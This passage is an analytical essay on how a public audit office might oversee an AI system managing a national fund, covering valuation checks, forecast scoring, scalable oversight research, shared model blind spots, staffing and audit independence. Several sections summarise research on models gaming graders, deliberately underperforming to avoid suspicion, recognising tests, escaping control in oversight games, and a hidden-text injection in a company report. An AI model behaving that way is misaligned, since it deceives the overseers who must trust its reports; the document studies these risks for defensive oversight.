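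Auditors can learn more by testing the process. They can check the arithmetic, compare the sales figures with the company's records, and see whether the assumptions are consistent. If the AI manager assumed cheap batteries when it valued a carmaker and expensive ones when it valued the battery maker, the auditors could report the contradiction without being experts on either company. But they would still not know whether 4% growth was a sensible forecast. The AI manager may have based it on thousands of documents, and its written reasoning may omit what mattered most.

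The auditors could also make their own estimate. If they expect growth of 3%, they get 16.7 billion, which is 3.3 billion lower than the AI manager's figure. Suppose the AI manager's valuations are typically wrong by 1 billion and the auditors' by 4 billion, with independent errors. The best guess then divides the gap in proportion to the squares of those errors, 1 to 16, so only a seventeenth of it, about 0.2 billion, is likely to be the AI manager's mistake. This calculation assumes that the AI manager is trying to be accurate, so it offers no protection against deliberate inflation.

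Under the standard, how much auditors need to check the work of an expert hired by management depends on the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, and on how well the auditors know the field. Auditors must also look for bias across individually reasonable estimates. If the AI manager's figure fell in the upper half of the reasonable range for 170 of 200 companies, each valuation might be defensible, but the pattern would still need an explanation.

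### Why returns settle little

An investor's returns are the obvious evidence of its competence, but they contain a great deal of luck. Analysts measure this with a few terms:

- **Active return** is the fund's return minus the return on its benchmark index.
- **Tracking error** is the standard deviation of the active return, which measures how much it typically varies from year to year.
- The **information ratio** is the average active return divided by the tracking error.
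- The **t-statistic** is the average active return divided by the amount by which luck alone would typically move that average. Researchers usually look for a value of about 2, which a manager with no skill would exceed about once in 40 tries.

Good and bad luck partly cancel out over time. If each year's luck is independent, the uncertainty in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, which gives the formula:

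t = information ratio × √years

*The Information Ratio*, a 1998 article in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, explains how the two measures are related. Suppose the example fund beats its benchmark by 0.25 percentage points a year, or 10 billion, with a tracking error of 0.5 points. Its information ratio is 0.5, so it needs 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. With a ratio of 0.25, it would need 64 years. Even a ratio of 1, which is exceptional over a long period, is weak evidence of skill after one year, because a manager with no skill has a 17% chance of achieving it in that time, according to the investment newsletter Firstlinks.

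Norway's sovereign wealth fund shows that even 27 years of results may not be enough to distinguish skill from luck. *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)* (Døskeland and Sjuve, 2025) reviewed the fund's results from 1998 to 2024 for the finance ministry. The fund had beaten its benchmark by an average of 0.27 percentage points a year before management costs, with an information ratio of 0.42. This gives a t-statistic of 2.2 if the monthly results are treated as independent. But good months tended to follow good months, so the 324 monthly results contained less information than independent ones would have. After allowing for this, the review found that a fund with no real advantage would have a 20% chance of an average at least that far from zero.

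They still concluded that active management had created substantial value, 611 billion kroner before costs. The fund did make this money, but it is impossible to tell from the record whether skill was the reason. The fund's 0.28-point shortfall in 2025 was slightly larger than its average annual gain.

A manager can also make its returns look better than they are by risking rare but large losses. A strategy that earns the example fund 10 billion in 19 years out of 20 and loses 190 billion in the other earns nothing on average. If the loss has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 60% chance that it will not happen in the first ten years, and the manager will look brilliant throughout.

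The supplier of an AI manager might replace the underlying model every year, so a 16-year record would describe 16 different managers. Examining the system's many decisions would not solve this problem, because one recession could affect thousands of them at once.

### Scoring forecasts

Auditors can learn more from a single year if they ask the AI manager for many separate predictions and record them before anyone knows the outcomes. A good question has a yes-or-no answer and names the source that will settle it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives the example of whether the first official estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%. For the battery maker, auditors might ask whether its audited accounts will show sales above 5 billion.

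The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, the auditor takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the AI manager thinks an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, it can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it reports 90% instead, it can expect 0.25.

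Suppose the fund lends to 10,000 companies, and 2,000 of them miss a payment during the year. The table compares three ways of forecasting which ones will.

| Forecaster | Probability of a missed payment | Calibration error | Credit for telling companies apart | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 20% for every company | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Cautious | 40% for 5,000 companies, including all 2,000 that miss a payment, and 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
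| Bold | 90% for 3,000 companies, including all 2,000 that miss a payment, and 0% for the rest | 0.016 | 0.093 | 0.083 |

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. The table splits the Brier score into parts, using a 1973 method described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Each score is 0.160 plus the calibration error, minus the credit for telling companies apart.

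The bold forecaster has the best score but is overconfident. Only two-thirds of the companies it gave a 90% chance of missing a payment did so. Suppose the fund can pay 80 for insurance that pays out 100 if one of these companies misses a payment. Based on the forecast, it would expect to gain 10, but at the true rate of 67% it would lose 13 on average. Auditors therefore need to check calibration separately from the score.

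They also need something to compare the score with. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a forecaster who knows only how often an event happens can score well if the event is rare. If 2% of companies missed payments, a forecaster who answered 2% every time would score about 0.02, which looks impressive.

Market prices are a harder test than human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, which makes the comparison less certain, but few auditors could match either group. However, on questions taken from prediction markets, both the AI systems and the superforecasters could see a recent market price. Dominus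 (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it after adjusting for the number of tests. An investor profits from knowing something the price does not reflect, so auditors should compare each of the AI manager's forecasts with the market price at the time.

The example fund could also make its own forecasts come true. If the AI manager had predicted that a company would not miss a payment, it could lend the company the money to make that payment. The audit office should therefore include many questions whose answers the fund cannot influence. It should also choose the questions itself, because the AI manager could pick easy ones.

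### Looking for contradictions

Auditors can detect some mistakes without waiting for the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that broke simple logical rules. They found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record. The researchers could tell that the chess program had made a mistake without being better at chess than it was.

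An auditor could ask the AI manager for the chance that the battery maker will miss a payment within one year, and separately for the chance within two years. If it answered 6% and 4%, at least one answer would be wrong, because the two-year period includes the first year.

Passing consistency checks is weak evidence of good judgment. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with access to web search. It often broke the rules of probability. A simple mathematical adjustment removed every contradiction they measured but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also removed the contradictions when used to reconcile the forecasts, but it made the score 4% worse. An operator could therefore make the AI manager's answers consistent without making them more accurate.

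### Research on weaker overseers

AI researchers have studied a similar problem called scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people who could question an unreliable AI assistant did much better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

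In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever had an established market. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser did not help. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

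People's improvement is encouraging, but they still chose the wrong one of two answers 42% of the time. An audit office could not criticise a 10 billion purchase on the basis of judgments with that error rate. The researchers also knew the right answers, whereas nobody knows how fast the battery maker will grow.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simpler arrangement that would suit an audit office better. One AI system proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker system judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked their claims instead of summarising them. A single criticism worked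 about as well as a longer exchange.

At the example fund, a critic might point out that the battery maker's largest contract ends in March, which an auditor could check by looking up the contract. But if the critic shares the AI manager's blind spots, it will miss the same problems. The experiments also used programming problems and logic puzzles, which a computer can mark. A critic's claims about contracts are as easy to check, but its claims about growth over the next 20 years are harder.

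The weakest judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having two AI advisers work through their disagreements together raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% compared with debate but lowered those of stronger judges.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains another approach, weak-to-strong training, which uses a weaker model's answers to train a stronger one. The hope is that the stronger model will learn the task without copying the weaker one's mistakes. In principle, auditors could label a few thousand past purchases as careful or careless and train the AI manager on the labels. But they would have no reliable way to know whether it had learned what careful investing is or only what auditors think it is. They would also be helping to build the system they later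 had to audit.

### Four games of oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tried to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven.

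The researchers used the results to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability. They allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success | Closest task at the example fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among the players by talking to them | 13.5% | Finding which of several AI agents is hiding something |
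| Debate | Choose between two opposing arguments | 51.7% | Deciding whether a valuation is too high |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a computer program | 10.0% | Finding a secret instruction in the trading software |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Keeping the AI manager under the operator's control |

The figure for debate looks best, but a judge could get 50% by tossing a coin. The other figures are so low that an audit relying on such methods alone would be almost worthless against a dishonest and much stronger system.

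These estimates come from lines fitted to the results of older models, so they are a rough guide at best. The researchers also told the opponents to deceive or escape, and an ordinary AI manager may have no such aim. An audit office can make more use of their finding that greater ability helped different sides in different games. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from it than overseers did, mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. An audit office should therefore prefer tasks that become easier to check as its own tools improve, such as testing whether a document supports a claim.

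### A manager that learns to please its auditors

Every test so far gives the AI manager a target it could optimize for. It could learn to stay below an alarm's threshold, or learn in training to please whoever scores it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work, or to do what its developers intend. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to find a way to tell them apart. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that used a grader's rewards throughout and included no safety training.

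They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
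|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. The experiment used only programming tasks and unreleased versions of one model, so it does not show that a finished product would behave this way. But an operator that rewarded an AI manager for good audit results would be training it under similar conditions.

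An audit office could adapt the method to the example fund. One copy of the AI manager would learn from invented documents that auditors care about this year's returns while parliament cares about the long term, and another copy would learn the opposite. If the first copy began to favor short-term profits, the auditors would know that it was following what it believed they wanted rather than the mandate. The audit office would need the right to have copies retrained, in addition to its right to run test cases.

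A model could game even this test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. They also cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that had obtained a task's answers without permission. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An AI manager trading on secret information could hide this the same way, by deliberately losing money on a few trades.

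### When the manager recognises a test

Auditors can check an AI manager's honesty by planting cases they know the answer to. They might put an error in a company's accounts that makes the fund's returns look better, then see whether the manager reports it. This works only if the manager treats planted cases like real ones.

Current models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to read records of AI systems at work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time and the worst 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model was its best at this task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined also represented the difference internally.

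A model may recognise a test without changing what it does. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which a model's behaviour on safety tests changed when researchers strengthened or suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

Suppose the example fund's AI manager hides half of the errors that make its returns look better, but reports every error it recognises as a test. The auditors plant 1,000 such errors, and it recognises 800 of them. It reports all 800 and half of the other 200, so the auditors see it hide 100 errors, or 10%, when the true rate is 50%.

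Auditors could make planted cases harder to recognise by building them from real companies' records and sending them through the fund's ordinary data feeds. They would have to block any resulting trades without the AI manager noticing. A better check is to compare what the AI manager told the operator about real decisions with bank records, contracts and company accounts. The auditors can do this for the decisions in their daily random sample, which the AI manager cannot predict.

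### What auditors could verify

For the battery maker, an audit office could report four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditors could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | If the fund owned the whole company and had not guaranteed its debts, it could lose at most 20 billion, or 0.5% of its assets | How likely the loss is |
| Consistency | The AI manager used the same battery prices for this company and for the carmaker | Whether those prices are right |
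| Calibration | About 10% of the companies that it gave a 10% chance of missing a payment did so | Whether this will hold for a new model or in a new kind of crisis |
| Honesty on planted cases | How many of the planted errors it reported | What it does when it believes that nobody is checking |

The auditors could not verify that growth of 4% was a better forecast than 3%. They would have to trust the AI manager's forecast based on its record on questions that someone could check. That record would be a reasonable basis for trust if the forecasts were similar, such as next year's sales at hundreds of manufacturers, but a poor one for a decision with few precedents, such as whether the country should stop making steel.

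The audit office could still tell parliament how much money depended on this trust. The AI manager values the battery maker at 3.3 billion more than the auditors do, a difference equal to a sixth of the manager's valuation. If unlisted companies made up a fifth of the fund, or 800 billion, and the same proportion applied to them all, about 133 billion of the fund's reported value would depend on judgments that the auditors could neither confirm nor refute.

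## The staff and tools an audit office would need

Few auditors could run tests like these without help. To audit the AI manager's sale of the example fund's ferry company shares, for instance, the audit office would need an investment specialist to judge whether 46 per share was a sensible valuation. A data engineer would find the right records in the fund's enormous log, and a machine learning specialist would rerun the decision hundreds of times. A forensic accountant, who gathers financial evidence that can stand up in court, would investigate the telephone call from the transport ministry. If the supplier refused to let anyone run the model, a lawyer would have to handle the refusal.

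Few people have all the skills required, so the office would need a mixed team. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Guide to the Audit of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Administration* (2026) gives equal weight to technical, organisational, legal and ethical aspects.

### What audit offices can do now

GAO has had a framework for auditing other agencies' AI since 2021, but it is still learning to use AI itself. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), GAO rated its own progress in five areas as foundational, developing or advanced. It rated governance, selection of AI projects, workforce and monitoring as developing, and data and infrastructure as foundational, the lowest rating. These ratings are only indirect evidence of how well GAO could audit someone else's AI.

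GAO still has to inventory its internal data and create a system for recording where the data behind an AI-assisted finding came from. An office that received the example fund's log would need such a system from the first day. GAO re-established the post of chief technology officer in June 2026 and is developing AI courses for its staff. Its auditors must review anything AI generates before using it, base it on sources they can check, and disclose that they used AI.

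Sweden's audit office started by giving all staff Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and encouraging them to experiment with it in their daily work. After six months, the Auditor General concluded that the main change was in employees' mindset (Gellerbrant Hagberg, 2026, *From Mystery to Practice*). Such experimentation may be a good way to overcome reluctance, but a change in mindset is not evidence that the audits improved. An assistant that only responds to auditors' questions also could not screen 200,000 decisions a day.

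The Swiss office is experimenting with AI agents that could do more of this work. *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) describes an agent that runs audit programs auditors have already approved. In a hypothetical example, it extracts 15,420 accounting entries, finds 127 unusual ones and ranks 23 as high risk. The auditors set the task and draw the conclusions. Willig and Schreyer recommend giving an agent one simple tool at first, such as a document search, and adding others as the auditors learn how it behaves.

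*Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) reports that the large accounting firms estimate AI agents will contribute 20 to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029. These firms have a commercial interest in the forecast, and a financial audit involves more routine checking than an audit of investment strategy.

Dutch auditors found that AI was little help when the data were missing. They "relied heavily on AI" to check whether businesses had received subsidies for energy-saving measures that the law already required (Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues, *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit to Determine Overlap*, 2026). The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Energy-saving obligation in combination with financial incentives* (2026) reports that ministers had fully or partly prevented such subsidies in 11 of 17 schemes.

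The Netherlands Court of Audit could not establish how much money the government had wasted by subsidising energy-saving measures that were already compulsory, according to its full report, *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?* One scheme paid sports clubs for insulation without recording whether they had insulated cavity walls, which was compulsory, or floors, which was not. The government also lacked a complete list of the businesses that the law covered. The auditors instead interviewed officials and published minimum and maximum estimates for four schemes.

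### Four ways to find specialists

The Dutch audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, had 313 staff and a budget of 48.9 million euros in 2025, or about 156,000 euros per person, according to its *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* (2026). It completed 95 investigations that year and relied heavily on the government's internal auditors for its financial audits. An office of this size could not easily spare a large team for one fund.

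Recruiting AI specialists is also difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) reports that less than 1% of American graduates specialising in AI chose government jobs, and that the US tax authority depends on temporary staff for its data science and AI work. The 1% figure is second-hand and covers only graduates, not experienced engineers who move into public service later.

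Suppose the example fund's audit office pays an experienced auditor 100,000 a year, while the fund's supplier pays a machine learning specialist 500,000. Paying 20 specialists the higher salary would cost the office 8 million a year more than paying them as auditors, which is 0.0002% of the fund's assets. The country could easily afford this, but public pay rules might not allow a specialist to earn five times as much as the auditor who leads the team. The legislature could exempt a few posts from those rules, or the office could look for staff elsewhere.

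| Source of staff | Cost | Pay gap | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hiring | Usually the lowest per day of work | The main obstacle | Staff may hope for a later job with the fund or its supplier |
| Secondment, or borrowing staff from another employer | Depends on how much of the salary the lender pays | Small if the lender keeps paying the usual salary | Staff may have to judge their own employer |
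| Outside experts | High per day, but the office pays only for the days it needs | Avoids the public pay scale but not the market price | Their firm may want work from the fund or the companies it owns |
| Shared international team | Split between countries | Smaller if the team can set its own salaries | Members' own countries may have funds that compete with this one |

Permanent staff would suit the daily testing, because they would get to know how the AI manager usually behaves. Outside experts would suit rare tasks, such as examining the model's weights. Universities would be a safer source of borrowed staff than AI suppliers, as long as the researchers did not depend on a supplier for funding.

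A shared team would be the cheapest way to get rare skills. If ten countries split the cost of 30 specialists at 500,000 each, every country would pay 1.5 million, the cost of hiring three specialists. European audit offices already cooperate on AI. In 2024 their regional organisation launched a parallel audit of how well governments had prepared for it, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *International parallel audit on artificial intelligence*.

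That audit did not require anyone to share a national fund's trading plans. Countries with competing funds might refuse to let foreign auditors see such plans, but they could still share software. Willig and Schreyer suggest that if audit offices described their tools in a common format, one office could adapt a test that another had written. But a fault in a shared test could mislead every office that used it.

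### A team for the example fund

With two hours for each alert and each randomly chosen decision, the office would need 84 people for the daily checks alone. The full team might look like this:

| Group | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 84 | Follow up 216 alerts and check 120 random decisions a day |
| Investment specialists | 10 | Examine valuations, strategy and risk |
| Machine learning specialists | 10 | Run experiments on the AI manager |
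| Data engineers | 8 | Store the log and compare it with bank and broker records |
| Forensic accountants | 4 | Investigate suspected fraud and secret instructions |
| Lawyers | 2 | Interpret the mandate and enforce access rights |
| Tool checkers | 2 | Test the audit office's own AI |

These 120 people are almost a quarter of the office's 500 staff. That is a large share for one audit, but the fund owns 60% of the country's productive capital. The machine learning specialists, data engineers and tool checkers could be the 20 named employees with standing access to the model and its pending trades. Investigators would see only the records of the cases assigned to them.

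If AI collected the evidence for each case and cut an investigator's time on it from two hours to 30 minutes, 21 investigators could do the work of 84, and the whole team would shrink to 57 people. The investigators would then depend on the AI to include all the relevant evidence.

### When the auditor's AI shares the manager's blind spots

Suppose the AI manager and the audit office's AI run on the same language model, which tends to overlook notes about restricted cash, money that a company holds but has promised to its lenders. The AI manager counts a shipping company's 3 billion of restricted cash as available and buys the shares. The AI auditor reads the same accounts, makes the same mistake and reports that the company has plenty of cash, so its agreement adds no evidence that the manager was right.

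If the AI manager makes 50 million decisions a year and one in 10,000 is faulty, it makes 5,000 faulty decisions a year. An AI auditor that misses 10% of errors would miss 500 of these if its mistakes were unrelated to the manager's. If the auditor shared the blind spots that caused half of the faulty decisions, it would miss all 2,500 of those and 10% of the rest, or 2,750 in total.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors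 even across companies. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because very different models can pick the same plausible wrong answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

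A model may also favour its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. Those models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. But at the example fund, an AI auditor with this bias might accept the AI manager's explanation of a purchase over a human analyst's sound objection.

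### Finding the errors that both systems miss

The audit office should at least use a model from a different developer. This would reduce the risk of favouritism and remove some shared errors, but the research suggests that the most capable models would still have many errors in common. The office would also have to check which model its supplier uses, because two suppliers may rent the same one.

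An audit office might have few developers to choose from. A multi-country audit published by the National Audit Office of Lithuania found that every country relied on outside providers for its AI infrastructure, and recommended managing the risk of depending on too few of them. Almost all the contributors to the ECA Journal (2026), the European Court of Auditors' magazine, raised the issue of dependence on a few large companies. The Dutch audit office had to revise its IT policy in 2025 because it depended on American cloud services.

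Evidence that does not pass through a language model can be more independent than a second model's output. A simple program could compare the shipping company's available cash with a figure its bank had confirmed. GAO also says AI cannot replace first-hand evidence from site visits. An auditor who visits a shipyard can see whether anyone is building ships there.

The office could measure how much the AI auditor misses by planting errors in copies of real files. If it planted 200 errors and the AI auditor missed 20, the true miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 7% and 15%. But people would have invented these errors, and they might not think of the ones that language models tend to overlook, so an AI auditor that caught every misplaced decimal point could still miss the restricted cash.

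The office could make the test more realistic by using the AI manager's own past mistakes, which might show up in bank records or corrected company accounts. The office would copy each mistake into a new file with different names and numbers, so that the AI auditor could not rely on remembering the case. This would probably be the best measure of shared blind spots, although it would leave out mistakes that nobody had discovered.

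People could find some of the faulty decisions the AI auditor misses by checking a random sample. Each person should write down a judgment before seeing the AI's, or they may adopt the AI's judgment as their own. But a sample of 30,000 decisions a year would include only about three faulty ones. If the AI auditor had missed two of them, the office would know it had a problem but could not estimate how large it was.

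The auditors could find more errors by concentrating on large purchases and on cases where two AI systems disagreed. They should still choose some decisions at random, because a search for disagreements will never find an error that both systems share.

### Who audits the auditor's AI

GAO mostly checks its AI internally. A council of its own experts reviews each proposed use, and another office periodically evaluates the agency's internal controls. GAO says it will consider stopping tools that cost too much or perform badly, but it has yet to develop some of the thresholds for this. It publishes a list of its AI uses, so outsiders can at least see what it has adopted.

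GAO relies on controls around the model, contract terms and supplier assurances to keep commercial models secure. An audit office that rents its AI could therefore find its own system as hard to examine as the fund's. It would need similar contract rights, including notice of each new version and the right to keep using the old one until it had tested the replacement.

Willig and Schreyer recommend detailed logs, independent review of what agents do, and access only to the tools each agent needs. Limited access would also help if someone tried to manipulate the AI auditor, for example by hiding text in a company's annual report that instructs any AI reading it to ignore a loss. A manipulated agent that could only read files and suggest findings would do less damage than one that could also close a case.

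The two tool checkers in the example team would report to the head of the office, because the investigators would have a reason to keep a tool that saved them time. Another country's audit office could repeat some of the checkers' tests every year, using old records that no longer revealed the fund's plans. The first office could then publish how many planted errors its AI had missed.

Each audit report should also disclose how the auditors used AI. The method description in the Algemene Rekenkamer's energy report does not mention AI, although the auditors later wrote that they had relied on it heavily. If auditors accused the example fund's operator of overpaying 3 billion for a company, the operator would have every reason to ask which model had produced the estimate, how often that model was wrong and whether a person had checked the result. An office that could not answer would struggle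 to defend its finding before the public accounts committee.

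## Keeping the auditor independent of a fund that owns most firms

An audit office with the right staff and tools also needs the freedom to publish what it finds. A government can take that freedom away by cutting the office's budget or choosing a compliant head. The example fund adds another danger, because almost everyone who might defend the office would depend on the fund for money.

### The international standards

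INTOSAI's Lima Declaration of 1977 set the basic rule that audit offices must be independent of the organisations they audit and protected against outside influence. It also accepted that no state institution can be absolutely independent, since each is part of the state.

The declaration says that auditors' careers must not depend on the organisations they audit, and that audit offices should also audit companies the state controls. These provisions would clash at the example fund, which controls so much of the economy that its auditors would have few other private employers to choose from.

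INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) sets out eight principles for the independence of supreme audit institutions (SAIs). The table adds an example of how someone could break each one.

| Principle | What it requires | How someone could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal framework | A detailed law that works in practice | Parliament weakens the audit law just before a critical report |
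| Head of the office | Appointment and removal free of government control, a long fixed term, and immunity for official acts | A minister dismisses the head for criticising the fund |
| Mandate | Free choice of what to audit and how | The government puts the AI manager's votes on company boards off limits |
| Access | All necessary documents, on time | The operator delivers the log a year late |
| Reporting | A right and duty to report at least once a year | The office may report on the fund only when the board asks |
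| Publication | Control over the content and timing of reports | The government makes the report an official secret, as Malaysia's did with the audit of its state fund 1MDB |
| Follow-up | A system for checking what happened to recommendations | Parliament never discusses the report |
| Resources | Enough money and staff, outside the government's control | The finance ministry halves the audit team |

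INTOSAI admitted in the declaration that no audit office met all the detailed provisions. The UN General Assembly encourages countries to apply both declarations "in a manner consistent with their national institutional structures", which leaves governments considerable room to do less.

### How well countries meet them

The INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports audit offices in developing countries, surveyed 166 offices around the world in 2023. Their average score for independence was 73 out of 100, according to the OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions*. Among offices that also took part in 2020, the score dropped by one point, the third decline in a row.

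About 44% of audit offices reported interference in their budgets, and 74% had to submit their budget requests through the finance ministry, which they also audit. Fewer than half had full access to information, compared with 70% in 2017, and 14% were not free to publish their reports.

These figures come mainly from the offices' own answers. An intimidated office might hide interference, and one that wants more money might exaggerate it. A one-point decline could easily be noise, but the loss of access to information is too large to dismiss.

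An audit office needs more than good laws to stay independent. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) found that 58% of the factors that offices credited with strengthening their independence were informal, such as trust and professional norms. It argues that a good reputation protects an office by making interference more damaging to politicians. For the same reason, attempts to weaken an office often begin with attacks on its credibility.

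### GAO since 2025

The US audit office, GAO, has had its independence tested under an elected government with a functioning legislature and courts. GAO works for Congress, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term.

The main dispute concerns money that Congress has approved and the president does not want to spend. A 1974 law lets the president withhold such money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. In September 2026, President Trump asked Congress to cancel more than $800 million with five days left in the financial year, so the money would expire before the 45 days were up. GAO told Congress that this was illegal (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). The Supreme Court had declined to block a similar cancellation of foreign aid in 2025, giving weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs.

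The White House budget director, Russ Vought, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan" (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). The administration also argues that GAO has no authority over it, because GAO belongs to the legislative branch. A government may sincerely believe its auditor is biased, but an accusation of partisanship is also the kind of attack on credibility that OECD/IDI warn about.

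Some members of Congress tried to cut GAO's budget. In 2025 a House subcommittee approved $415 million for the following year, a 48% cut, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget*. A Senate committee backed $812 million instead, and GAO received about that amount, the same as the year before. In May 2026 a House committee proposed $611.9 million, $200 million less than GAO was receiving, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). Its bill would also have stopped GAO from suing over withheld money without specific permission from Congress.

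Senate Republicans responded in November with a draft that raised GAO's budget to $860 million and left out the restriction on lawsuits (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). As of early December, the two chambers had not agreed. The cuts have so far remained proposals, but for two years in a row GAO has had to plan for the possible loss of a quarter to a half of its funding.

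GAO also lacks a permanent head. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and GAO (2026) still listed Orice Williams Brown as Acting Comptroller General in November 2026. By law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties must recommend at least three candidates to the president. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Republican leaders skipped the commission's deliberations. One afternoon, committee staff gave some Democratic offices until 8 a.m. the next day to submit names. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, said Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could have submitted a list.

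Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, which has clashed with GAO since Trump's first term. The committee had advanced the nomination by 1 December, but Republican Senator Thom Tillis kept it out of a group vote on nominees (Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

GAO has had long vacancies before, and the previous two each lasted more than two years. A more serious concern is that Ueland would have to judge disputes with his former colleagues. He might still prove independent, because a Comptroller General's term outlasts that of the appointing president. But if he did not, Congress could be stuck with him until 2041.

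GAO has kept publishing despite the pressure. By its own count, it issued 663 reports and other products in the 2026 financial year and made 1,173 new recommendations. However, outsiders cannot tell whether its auditors avoided any subjects.

### Who depends on the fund

The dispute over GAO concerns spending that some politicians want to control. Politicians of any party would have a financial reason to prefer a weak audit of the example fund.

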